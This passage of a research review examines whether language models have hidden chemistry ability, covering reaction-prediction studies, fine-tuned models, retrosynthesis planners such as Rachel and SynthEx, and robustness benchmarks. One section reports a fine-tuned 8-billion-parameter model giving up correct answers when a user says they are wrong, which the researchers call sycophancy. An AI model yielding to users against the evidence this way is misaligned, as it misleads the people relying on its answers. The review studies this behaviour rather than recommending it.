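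Given such a prompt, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra usually predicted no reaction, while Opus 5 usually predicted that some reaction had taken place and gave a product. On reductions, 413 of Kimi K3's 445 wrong answers repeated a molecule from the question, as did 440 of GPT-6 Astra's 445, but only 10 of Opus 5's 269.

These three types of reaction account for more than 95 percent of Opus 5's lead of almost 16 points over GPT-6 Astra. On the other reactions combined, Opus 5 got about 83.4 percent right, GPT-6 Astra 82.5 and Kimi K3 72.9. The lead therefore mostly reflects how the models handled incomplete questions.

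Aneesh and colleagues call Kimi K3's answers genuine errors, because looser matching doesn't make them correct. That seems a little harsh. A chemist who saw a single stable molecule and the words "no reagents" could reasonably answer that nothing happens. But the task in the prompt was to give the most likely product, which implies that there was a reaction. Opus 5 also scored 81.3 percent on protecting groups, so the structure alone is often enough to guess what the chemists did.

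### Whether Kimi K3 knew the missing chemistry

Kimi K3 handled these reaction types much better when it could see the product. Aneesh and colleagues showed it 40,000 other reactions from the same dataset, each with the recorded product, and asked it to explain them. The set included 3,542 reductions and 445 oxidations. They reported that Kimi K3 could explain the transformations well, even though the reagents were often missing here too.

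This suggests that Kimi K3 has knowledge of reductions that its low test scores don't reflect. A model that can recognise a ketone turning into an alcohol and describe how that happens has much of the knowledge it would need to predict the same change.

But explaining a known result is easier than predicting one. Given both structures, a model can compare them, find the atoms that changed and name a reaction that would cause the change. To predict the product, it has to work out which part of the molecule will react and what it will become. Kimi K3 also explained different reactions from the ones it failed on, so its explanations can't show that it had learned the answers to those.

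The researchers also did not systematically check whether the explanations were correct. The one they print in full names the wrong nitrogen atom at one point but otherwise describes the reaction correctly.

A direct test would be to repeat the failed questions with the reagent restored, or with a note that the record omitted it. If Kimi K3's accuracy on reductions then rose from 2.6 percent to near its 82 percent on carbon–carbon bonds, most of the failure would have come from how it read the question. Any remaining gap would point to a real weakness. Even a complete recovery would only weakly support the claim that such models have many unknown abilities, because it would reveal familiar chemistry that a leading model was already expected to know.

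### Training smaller models on the explanations

Aneesh and colleagues collected the explanations to train two Qwen models. They fine-tuned each model to read a question, write Kimi K3's explanation and then give the recorded product. Next, they trained each model on its own answers, first by fine-tuning it mainly on the correct ones, then by training it to prefer a correct answer over a similar wrong one. They call the resulting models Resonance.

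| Percentage correct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| After training on Kimi K3's explanations | 31.0 | 79.0 |
| After training on its own correct answers | 38.9 | 79.3 |
| After training on pairs of answers | 42.8 | 79.6 |

After learning from Kimi K3's explanations, the 27-billion-parameter model scored well above Kimi K3. Part of the improvement came from finishing its answers. Before training, the model completed its reasoning within the token limit on only 40.8 percent of the questions, and it got 54.2 percent of those right. After training, it answered in a few hundred tokens. The questions it finished before training may have been the easier ones, so 54.2 percent probably overstates its original ability across the whole test.

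The model also learned how the dataset records reactions. After training on thousands of reductions with no reagent listed, it stopped predicting that nothing would happen and got 67.0 percent of such reductions right. About 70 percent of its lead over Kimi K3 came from reductions, oxidations and removals of protecting groups. On the remaining reactions it still scored about 82 percent, compared with Kimi K3's 73 percent, so it had learned more than the dataset's recording conventions. The training text contained both the recorded products and the explanations, so it is difficult to say how much of the gain came from the explanations.

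The same training text had a much smaller effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. On reactions that form rings containing elements other than carbon, the smaller model still got none right, while the larger one got 42.7 percent right. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that pretraining, rather than the quality of the explanations, limited the smaller model. This is plausible, but the models differ in both size and pretraining, and the researchers trained each version only once.

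For the smaller model, the first stage looks more like teaching than elicitation. Before training, showing the model eight worked examples raised its accuracy to only about 2 percent, and in more than half of its valid answers it just copied the starting material. As in the MiST experiments, the model needed some basic competence before it could learn from its own successes.

The two later stages mostly made existing ability more reliable. In the repeated-sampling test, they raised the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt from 28.7 to 41.6 percent, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose only from 63.8 to 67.9 percent. After the first stage alone, choosing the model's most common answer out of nine gave 46.1 percent accuracy, higher than a single answer after all three stages.

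### Correct answers that the smaller model gave up

Aneesh and colleagues also tested how firmly the smaller model held to its answers. After each answer, they sent a second message whose wording did not depend on whether the answer was right. When the message said the answer was wrong, the model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training. When the message neutrally asked it to review its work, it abandoned 3 to 6 percent. It corrected about 6 percent of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, so criticism lowered its accuracy overall.

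The researchers describe this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user says. Their measurements also suggest that the answers were unstable even without criticism. When the model answered the same question again from scratch, it lost 25 to 42 percent of its correct answers. But it also fixed about 17 percent of its wrong ones, nearly three times as many as it did after criticism.

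Asking the model to think longer or consider alternatives didn't improve its accuracy either, although more reasoning had helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on ChemIQ. Training may have removed a useful habit of reconsidering its reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every answer. Only 11 percent of the Kimi K3 explanations it was trained on contained such a phrase, and after training, 13 percent of its own answers did.

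All these results come from the 8-billion-parameter model. Aneesh and colleagues did not repeat the tests on the larger Resonance model, Kimi K3, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from these results whether frontier models give up correct chemistry as easily.

### A trillion-parameter model taught scientific tasks

In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory describes a mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, trained for science. The developers expanded an earlier model and continued its pretraining on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. As part of this work, they turned records from chemical databases such as PubChem into readable prose. When the answer to a scientific task was only a number or a short conclusion, they used another model to help write out the reasoning behind it.

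The resulting model did well on the scientific tasks but not unusually well on general ones:

| Benchmark | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolInstruct (small molecules) | 74.8 | 53.5 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) | 48.8 | 20.0 | 12.3 | 34.6 |
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 72.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
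| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

Kimi K2.5 also has about a trillion parameters and uses more of them for each token, 32 billion compared with 22 billion. It also did slightly better than Intern-S1-Pro on general knowledge and mathematics, so neither size nor a general advantage can explain Intern-S1-Pro's 21-point lead on small molecules. The most likely cause is the scientific training, and 6 trillion tokens is far too much to count as light elicitation. Intern-S1-Pro's chemistry scores are therefore mainly evidence of what developers can teach a model of this size.

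They are weaker evidence of what Kimi K2.5 might already be able to do. The developers ran the three scientific benchmarks in the table without extended reasoning, and models did poorly on ChemIQ without it. SmolInstruct comes with more than three million training examples. If the developers used them, Intern-S1-Pro was trained on the exact question formats, while the general models may have lost marks for answering in the wrong format.

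A larger model may also learn more from the same training data. On 21 biological tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 points, compared with 39.24 for a specialised model trained on the same underlying data. Size may not be the only reason, because the developers had also improved how the data was presented. They did not make a similar comparison for chemistry.

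## Chemistry evidence from planning whole syntheses

A model that predicts most single reactions correctly may still plan poor syntheses, because each step has to work on the molecules that earlier steps produce. Whole routes therefore test more of a model's chemistry than single reactions. They are also harder to grade, because the only conclusive check is to make the compound.

### Why a route is harder than its steps

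Okaramine M shows how the steps of a synthesis depend on each other. Joining two identical tryptophan units is the obvious shortcut, because both halves of the molecule come from tryptophan, but Armstrong and colleagues note that this gives a low yield. The published route and the SynthEx plan both join two different tryptophan derivatives instead. The two plans differ in when they add the silicon group, which can end up on both indoles if chemists add it after joining the halves. The reaction that adds the group is much the same in both, so a test of single steps would probably not distinguish the plans.

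Losses also accumulate. Suppose a route has nine steps, and each one turns 80 percent of the material into the desired product. If the steps run in a single line, only 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent, of the material ends up in the final product. If chemists instead make two halves in four steps each and join them in the ninth, no material goes through more than five steps, and the figure rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Chemists call the second plan convergent, and a program that scores each step separately would not account for its higher yield.

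The number of possible plans grows very quickly too. With 50 reactions to consider at each step, there are almost 16 billion six-step sequences.

### How conventional planners search

Conventional planning programs split the problem in two. One part proposes single backward steps, often by applying templates extracted from recorded reactions, mostly in patents. A neural network ranks the templates that fit the molecule, and each template gives a set of possible precursors.

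The other part decides which precursors to explore further. The program stores its options as a branching tree. One reaction is enough to make a molecule, but that reaction needs all of its starting materials, so a single unobtainable precursor rules it out. The search ends when every branch of some route reaches a compound in the stock list. AiZynthFinder, a widely used open-source planner, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising branches but still tries some neglected ones. Other planners estimate how difficult each partial route would be once completed and extend the easiest.

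A planner of this kind can combine known reactions in new ways, but it can't propose a reaction it has no template for. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this matters most for natural products, because their syntheses need unusual ring-forming reactions that are too rare in patents to produce reliable templates. A language model's training data may include textbooks and research papers that describe those reactions.

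### Two scores that are hard to compare

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how well a general language model can plan a route by itself. In *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning*, Zuo, Fan and colleagues tested four large models on RetroBench, a benchmark built from patent reactions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 1.9 percent, and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 1.0 percent. But when Li and colleagues prompted GPT-5.5 directly, without their planning environment, it produced closed routes for 95 of 120 targets (79 percent).

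| | RetroBench | Direct prompting in the Rachel study |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Targets | from a test set of 5,838, based on patents | 120, based on patents |
| Condition for success | starting materials match a recorded set, and the route is no deeper than the recorded one | the route is complete, and every starting material has a source |
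| Result | 1.0 to 1.9 percent | 79 percent |

RetroBench and the Rachel study differ most in their conditions for success. Suppose the recorded route to aspirin starts from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A plan that used another source of the acetyl group would fail on RetroBench, even if the reaction worked well. A plan that went back another step, to phenol and carbon dioxide, would also fail. Both plans would count as closed in the Rachel study if suppliers sold the starting materials.

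But the Rachel criterion can accept routes that include unworkable reactions, because it doesn't test whether the reactions work. Zuo and colleagues therefore chose the stricter criterion. They point out that reported success rates on whole routes are 85 to 94 percent for planners built on single-step models with a top-five accuracy of 60 to 80 percent. A search that tries thousands of options will often find a path to purchasable materials, but that path may include a reaction that would fail.

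The models also differ. Zuo and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models and allowed each model one attempt per target, though they gave the models worked examples and turned on their reasoning modes where possible.

The difficulty of the targets probably explains less of the gap. About three quarters of the RetroBench test routes are at most three steps deep, and the recorded routes for the 120 Rachel targets average 3.6 steps in total. But the models' own routes can be much longer. On 58 targets that Li and colleagues compared in detail, the routes GPT-5.5 built inside Rachel averaged 6.0 steps, while the recorded routes averaged 3.4. RetroBench's depth limit could rule out many routes like these.

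Kimi K2.5's 1.0 percent is therefore poor evidence that a trillion-parameter model can't plan syntheses, and GPT-5.5's 79 percent doesn't show that it plans them well. Running both models on the same targets and marking their routes both ways would show how much of the gap comes from the marking.

### A small model trained for RetroBench

Programs trained for RetroBench can meet its strict criterion fairly often. The best earlier planner in the comparison by Zuo and colleagues reached 42.1 percent. Their own model, ReTriP, has only 8 billion parameters and uses no search program, but it reached 39.7 percent in one attempt.

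ReTriP's base model scored zero, even with a worked example in the prompt, so the training mostly taught it new skills. Zuo and colleagues trained it on routes to about 46,000 molecules, each written in 20 ways, and on explanations from a larger model. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 33.9 to 36.6 percent. The training also showed the model which starting materials the benchmark's routes tend to use. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliarity with these conventions partly explains the general models' low scores.

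The last improvement, from 36.6 to 39.7 percent, came from a separate program that chose which of several equivalent SMILES strings to give the unchanged planning model. When the model planned from 16 different strings and Zuo and colleagues took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 45.5 percent. Using only one string had therefore hidden some of ReTriP's ability. The gain also shows that its planning depended on the notation.

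### A language model inside Rachel

In Rachel, GPT-5.5 works backwards from the target one reaction at a time. It can choose one of Rachel's built-in operations or write its own set of precursors. Rachel carries out the change and checks, for example, where each atom comes from and whether other parts of the molecule would interfere. It blocks some proposals and returns others with warnings, leaving the model to decide whether to accept them. Rachel also stores an overall plan, which the model can revise, and a sketch of the next few steps.

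The model determines when to stop, without information on whether a supplier sells a given compound. After it finishes, Li and colleagues freeze the route and look up each starting material in PubChem and its vendor records.

They compared GPT-5.5 in Rachel with direct prompting and two other systems. AOT\* places routes from a language model in a search tree, while SyntheLite has a language model guide a search that uses templates. These are the numbers of targets with closed routes:

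| | 120 patent targets | 25 difficult targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Rachel | 111 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 prompted directly | 95 | 15 |
| AOT\* | 95 | 14 |
| SyntheLite | 83 | 6 |

The 25 difficult targets come from studies of molecular probes and chemical biology. The studies behind 24 of them appeared in 2026, after GPT-5.5's reported cutoff of 1 December 2025, so the model is less likely to have seen these routes than the patent ones. Direct prompting still closed 15 of the 25, and using Rachel helped more than it did on the patent targets.

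The model revised its initial overall plan for 35 of the patent targets and 23 of the difficult ones. In one case, the first plan left a complicated ring system intact and included no method for making it. In the revised plan, the model built the ring system from two simpler pieces, and the final route included that step.

### How much credit belongs to the environment

Li and colleagues tested the model's contribution by having fixed rules make the decisions in Rachel instead. One rule picked the step that simplified the molecule most, another picked the step with the highest built-in score, and the third picked at random. These rules completed only 6 to 15 of the 120 patent routes, although they found a permitted step at 96 percent of their decision points. A series of permitted steps therefore often failed to reach obtainable materials.

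This shows that Rachel doesn't solve the problem by itself, but the rules were a weak baseline. They chose each step without considering later ones, and they seem to have been limited to Rachel's built-in operations, whereas GPT-5.5 could also write its own reactions.

Another experiment suggests that the freedom to write reactions was essential. Li and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 in charge and removed one part of Rachel at a time:

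| Removed from Rachel | Difficult targets closed, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| The option to propose its own reactions | 2 |
| The stored overall plan | 17 |
| The sketch of the next few steps | 16 |
| Detailed explanations from the checks | 18 |
| The whole environment (direct prompting) | 15 |

Most of the chemistry in the difficult routes therefore came from the model. Rachel mainly kept track of a long plan and pointed out mistakes. Removing any one of the planning aids lowered the model's score most of the way back to its level under direct prompting.

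By this measure, GPT-5.5 alone closed 86 percent as many patent routes as it did in Rachel, and 63 percent as many difficult ones. The additional routes it closed in Rachel fit the hidden-capability hypothesis fairly well, because the same weights did better with a different way of working. But part of the gain could also come from the chemical knowledge in Rachel's rules, or from the long session, which gives the model many more chances to reason than a direct prompt does.

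The smaller differences between versions may be due to chance. Li and colleagues ran each reduced version once per target, and some settings differed from those of the full system. It is impossible to tell from 17 and 18 successes whether the stored plan matters more than the detailed explanations.

### Whether the reactions look sound

Closure is weak evidence about the reactions between the target and the starting materials, so Li and colleagues checked those reactions with two specialised programs that predict a reaction's products from its reactants. A step counted as supported if both programs included the intended product among their top ten predictions. On the 58 patent targets they compared in detail, 57.4 percent of the steps in Rachel's routes were supported. Only 71.7 percent of the steps in the recorded patent routes were supported, so the programs miss many reactions that chemists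 have reported.

On the difficult targets, support fell to 67 of 308 steps, or 21.8 percent. The two programs may be unreliable on unusual molecules, and neither received the reaction conditions, but many of the steps could also be wrong. These routes most need checking because they are the best evidence that the model can plan beyond what it has read, and because they average almost 13 steps each. Rachel's own checks don't establish whether the steps are correct either. Li and colleagues describe them as lightweight, and the final difficult routes include 246 proposals that the checks marked as lacking some evidence.

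Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also rated the 58 sets of patent routes without knowing which system had produced them. Both gave Rachel the highest average overall score, though Opus 5 scored direct prompting almost as high. Both rated the selectivity problems in the directly prompted routes as slightly more manageable. Rachel seems to have helped GPT-5.5 finish routes more than it improved their chemistry. No human experts have yet reviewed the routes to the difficult targets.

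### SynthEx on natural products

Armstrong and colleagues tested SynthEx on 1,098 natural products for which the NPAtlas database listed no total synthesis. Most were large molecules with several rings and many centres whose three-dimensional arrangement matters.

For each target, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes three strategies and writes out a route for each strategy. If a precursor is not for sale, SynthEx passes it to AiZynthFinder for a short search.

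| | Targets solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AiZynthFinder alone | 151 | 13.8% |
| Language-model layer alone | 275 | 25.0% |
| Both combined | 702 | 63.9% |

The conventional planner completed 427 of the 702 solved targets. It mostly failed when it started from the whole molecule, but worked well after the language model had broken the target into simpler pieces. A longer search probably wouldn't have helped. Armstrong and colleagues ran AiZynthFinder alone for up to 30 minutes per target, and it solved 80 percent of a group of simpler molecules but only 4 percent of the largest group of complex ones.

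The comparison favours SynthEx in one important way, because its language model can write any change to a molecule and so can reach purchasable materials through an impossible reaction. AiZynthFinder's templates keep its steps close to recorded reactions. SynthEx relies on copies of Gemini to find and repair faulty steps, and six rounds of repair reduced the share of steps marked as faulty from about 27 to 6 percent. If faults were independent, the chance that a ten-step route contained none would rise from about 4 to 54 percent. However, the same model writes, checks and repairs the routes, so it may miss its own errors.

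NameRXN, a program with an expert-written dictionary of reaction types, provides some independent evidence that the steps are recognisable chemistry. It matched 79 percent of the steps that did not form a ring, and 67 percent of those that did, to a known type. Its overall recognition rate was about the same as for a sample of patent reactions. A reaction of a known type may still not work on a particular molecule.

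SynthEx chose reactions that were unusual by patent standards. When Armstrong and colleagues gave its intermediate products to RetroChimera, a leading single-step model trained on a large commercial reaction collection, RetroChimera's first answer matched SynthEx's precursors only 13.5 percent of the time, and only 2.3 percent of the time for ring-forming steps. Some mismatches may be mistakes by SynthEx, and others may be good alternatives. Gemini has probably read about many of these reactions in accounts of other syntheses. The evidence therefore suggests that Gemini can apply known but uncommon reactions to new molecules, which goes beyond recalling a route but doesn't require inventing a reaction.

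### The review by ten chemists

Armstrong and colleagues also asked ten chemists from three total-synthesis groups to compare SynthEx's key steps with published ones. The chemists saw the target and one step at a time, without knowing the step's source. They gave 1,040 sets of ratings to 148 steps, scoring feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality from 1 to 5.

The researchers compared the scores using Cliff's delta:

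δ = P(SynthEx step scores higher) − P(published step scores higher)

Here P is the probability for a randomly chosen pair of steps, one from each source. A value of 0 means neither source tends to score higher.

| | δ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.08 |
| Strategic value | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Elegance | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.03 |
| Overall quality | −0.09 | −0.14 to 0.01 |

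Only the difference in strategic value was statistically detectable. If there were no ties, a δ of −0.14 would mean the published step scored higher in 57 percent of pairs and the SynthEx step in 43 percent. Most of this difference came from one of the three groups.

The selection of targets matters more than the size of these differences. Armstrong and colleagues began with 138 usable syntheses published after Gemini's cutoff. SynthEx produced routes to 70 of the targets, and a language model classified 47 of those routes as similar in strategy to the published ones. The chemists saw steps only from those 47, so their review left out every target that SynthEx failed to solve and every target where its route used a different strategy, including any bad strategies.

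This selection made the comparison of individual steps fairer, as the researchers intended, but the comparison can't show how often SynthEx finds a good plan. The chemists didn't rate whole routes either.

The chemists also often disagreed about how good a step was, which makes real differences harder to detect. The leaders of all three groups are co-authors of the study, though hiding the source of each step should have limited any bias. When SynthEx found a strategy like the published one, specialists judged its key steps to be about as feasible as those that chemists had carried out. Even with the study's weaknesses, this is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only produces superficially chemical text.

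### Judging routes instead of writing them

Language models can also judge routes produced by another program. Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called Synthegy, in *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*. A chemist describes the desired strategy in ordinary language, such as forming a certain ring early. A conventional planner proposes routes, and the language model comments on their steps and scores how well each route fits the request.

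The researchers compared these scores with those from scripts written for each request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, while GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance, even on short routes. All the models had trouble with long routes, of up to 50 reactions, often because they discussed several reactions together and missed details. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long routes better.

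Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked on both systems, report that the model's rankings in Synthegy agreed with those of human experts. The agreement was about how well a route fits a stated strategy, so a model could judge this well and still miss a reaction that would fail.

Bran and colleagues had models judge routes because models at the time often wrote invalid SMILES strings. SynthEx also depends on a model's ability to judge reactions when it looks for faulty steps.

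### Plans that another program can run

Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning*, found an extreme example of a format hiding an ability. They asked models to express syntheses in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a computer. A PDDL file lists actions, what each one requires and what it produces. For example, an action might require salicylic acid and acetic anhydride and produce aspirin. A separate planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In this study, an "executable" plan is one that the program can process, not necessarily one that a chemist could follow in a laboratory.

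All seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, failed on every problem when they had to write a PDDL file directly from SMILES strings. Yoo and colleagues then divided the task into stages, in which the models matched molecule labels to structures, organised the reactions into starting materials and products, and then wrote the file. The strongest models solved every problem when they were given correct information at each stage. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also solved every problem when each stage used the model's own output from the previous stage.

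The study is still weak evidence of hidden chemistry skill. The reactions came from a fixed set of known pathways, and the planning program did the searching, so the models mainly had to translate information accurately. Several weaker models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed even with the task divided into stages, so the stages helped only models that could already do each part.

### Agents with chemistry tools

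Rachel and SynthEx are chemistry agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. *Crucible* describes two early agents. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and Coscientist combined a language model with web search, code and laboratory automation to plan and run experiments.

The *Crucible* benchmark tested 14 models as agents with access to 75 chemistry tools. In the retrosynthesis tasks, an agent could submit up to ten routes and succeeded if the recorded patent route was among them. This scoring method has the same drawback as RetroBench's. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 across all tasks, and synthesis planning was one of the two hardest areas. The 14 models did not include GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini.

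Agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though their tools had run without errors. Access to a good planner therefore does not guarantee a good plan, because the model still has to interpret the planner's output. The agents' abilities were also uneven. The model that ranked twelfth overall was the best at choosing experiments to improve a reaction's yield, which fits the view that chemistry ability is patchy better than the view that it is a single general skill.

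### A closed route is not a completed synthesis

A closed route is a proposal on paper. To carry it out, chemists must find conditions under which every step works, control the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms and isolate enough of each intermediate to continue. Li and colleagues did no laboratory synthesis, and Armstrong and colleagues did not run SynthEx's routes. Armstrong and colleagues also had not verified that SynthEx's reactions would give the right three-dimensional arrangement, and their reviewers found some errors in selectivity and feasibility.

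Jieping Zhu, one of SynthEx's co-authors, leads a group that had tried to close one of melonine's rings with a reaction like the one that organisms may use. The attempt failed because two parts of the molecule got in each other's way, and it couldn't bend into the necessary shape. SynthEx proposed the same type of ring closure, but on an intermediate with a double bond where the earlier intermediate had a single bond. Zhu's group thinks this change could remove the obstruction.

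Armstrong and colleagues find it impressive that SynthEx arrived at an idea experts had considered worth testing. But a 2021 study had already discussed a similar ring closure in nature, so Gemini's training data may have included it. SynthEx may also have included the double bond for unrelated reasons. Neither possibility affects whether the route works, which the group intends to test.

The researchers have also published 3,243 SynthEx routes as dated predictions, which they plan to compare with new syntheses of the same molecules as chemists publish them. A match would show that chemists had independently chosen a similar plan and made it work. If the routes differ, someone would still have to test the SynthEx route in the laboratory.

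## Tests that tell hidden ability from shallow competence

A test helps decide between the two hypotheses only if they predict different results for it. The tests below distinguish between the hypotheses better than exam scores do, though each can mislead.

| Test | If the ability is real but hidden | If the competence is shallow | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material published after the cutoff | scores hold up on new targets of equal difficulty | scores fall towards those of a lookup program | the answer leaked, or the new target needs only routine chemistry |
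| Altered rules or irrelevant changes | the model follows the new rule and ignores what doesn't matter | the model answers the familiar version | the altered version is harder, or the model misread it |
| New combinations of known steps | success is close to what the single steps would predict | success depends on whether the steps have appeared together before | the combination was in the training text |
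| Patterns of error | errors increase with difficulty | errors increase with unfamiliarity, and related answers conflict | rare problems are often harder too |
| Replacing the model's decisions | results collapse when simple rules or a lookup take over | results barely change | the replacement was too weak |

If competence is patchy, these results should differ between types of reaction but stay stable within each type.

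### New material

Gabe Gomes, whose group built the chemistry agent Coscientist, and his student Robert MacKnight recommend testing models on information that became available after training. They told Smith (2025), in *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, that current evaluations often test only whether a model can retrieve knowledge. They also want testers to check whether a model chooses sensible tools and adapts when one fails.

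A model may succeed even on new material by using a familiar method, and a drop in the score can also mislead. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model was much less accurate on reactions from 2025 than on older ones, even when it had seen the reaction type in fine-tuning. The newer reactions may be harder or recorded differently, so testers need old and new targets of similar difficulty.

Another way to get new questions is to generate them with a program. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes scores depend less on published questions, but a model may still have learned how the generator works or learned shortcuts that work on its questions.

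### Altered rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks but kept the method of solving them the same. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, where digits carry at nine instead of ten, the answer is 63. A model with a general method for addition should do about equally well in both bases, while one that relies on memorised sums should do worse in base 9.

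The 11 tasks also included running programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension checks, such as asking for the next number in base 9, to test whether a model had understood the new rule.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. This is evidence that the models were neither relying purely on recall, which would not have beaten chance, nor using a fully general method, whose performance would not have dropped so much. However, the models date from 2023.

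Newer models still have trouble when an unusual rule competes with a familiar one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether models apply the version of a statute that governs a case. All nine model configurations in the main test scored above 70 percent on cases under the new law and below 25 percent on cases under the old law. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old-law cases. The models were given a default instruction, so a reminder to check which version applies might narrow the gap.

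An altered task can also require an extra step. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compared two kinds of "what if" question about computer programs. Both required a model to work out what happens after a change, but for the second kind it first had to infer hidden facts from what had already happened. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on the first kind but scored below half on the second. Someone who treated the two as equally hard might wrongly conclude that the models relied on familiar questions.

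Newer models don't always do better on altered tasks, either. *A2RBench* (2026) includes puzzles in which the usual symbols have been replaced. On a subset of 108 tasks, it reports scores of 38 percent for GPT-5 and 23 percent for the later GPT-5.4. The paper attributes the difference to how much the models reasoned and their solution strategies, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is less capable.

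In chemistry, testers can change a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong but the reaction is still possible. Acetic anhydride normally reacts with the nitrogen of 4-aminophenol, but if a protecting group covers that nitrogen, it should react with the oxygen instead. A model that still attaches the acetyl group to the nitrogen is probably following the familiar example. But a model that misses the protecting group in the SMILES string will make the same mistake, so a tester should first ask it which groups are free to react.

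### Irrelevant changes

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates. They made 50 variants of each problem by filling in new names and numbers, then tested 25 models. Most models scored higher on the original problems than on typical sets of variants, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. GPT-4o scored almost as high on the variants as on the originals.

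Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the irrelevant clause is "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same problem without the clause usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

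A later analysis weakens the evidence from the changed numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and allowed for the fact that variants of the same problem are not independent. They modelled the chance P of a correct answer as:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × v + c × g + u

Here v is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, g measures how large the numbers in the problem are, and u is the difficulty of the template. The coefficient b measures the effect of being a variant after controlling for number size and template difficulty. Without the number-size term, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change. The variants contained larger numbers on average, which explained four of those eight changes.

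A non-significant result doesn't prove that the models were unaffected, since 100 original problems is a small sample. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the irrelevant clauses or the OpenAI models. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easier numbers, many models would show a drop for the same reason, and their agreement would add little evidence.

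Other apparent failures may come from errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests, using changes such as rewording, spelling errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. The stronger models handled superficial changes well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled added context that GPT-4o-mini could not. All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, they also tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. The models all predate 2026, but the results show that sensitivity to irrelevant text is not a fixed property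 of language models.

A chemistry test could mention the colour of the flask or an inert compound, neither of which should change the predicted product. Testers would have to choose the compound carefully, because one that seems inert may react under some conditions.

### New combinations of known steps

Testers can measure how well a model combines reactions it knows by first testing it on each step separately. If it gets three steps right 90, 80 and 85 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it should complete the whole sequence about 61 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85). A score near 61 percent would suggest that the model can combine the steps, while a score of 20 percent would show that knowing them separately was not enough to complete the sequence reliably.

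The shallow-competence hypothesis also predicts, more specifically, that success depends on whether the same combination has appeared in the training text. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Dziri and colleagues, who in 2023 represented problems as networks of calculations and found that complete parts of these networks appeared in the training data much more often for correct answers than for incorrect ones. But common combinations may also be easier, so the comparison needs problems of equal difficulty.

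GSM-Symbolic also tested longer problems. One version asked for the cost of a phone call with two rates, and harder versions added a third rate and then a discount. Accuracy fell faster as the problems got longer. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate per step, each added step would instead reduce accuracy by less than the last. But the added clauses did not each add exactly one step, and a discount may be harder than another rate, so the faster decline is consistent with shallow competence but does not establish it.

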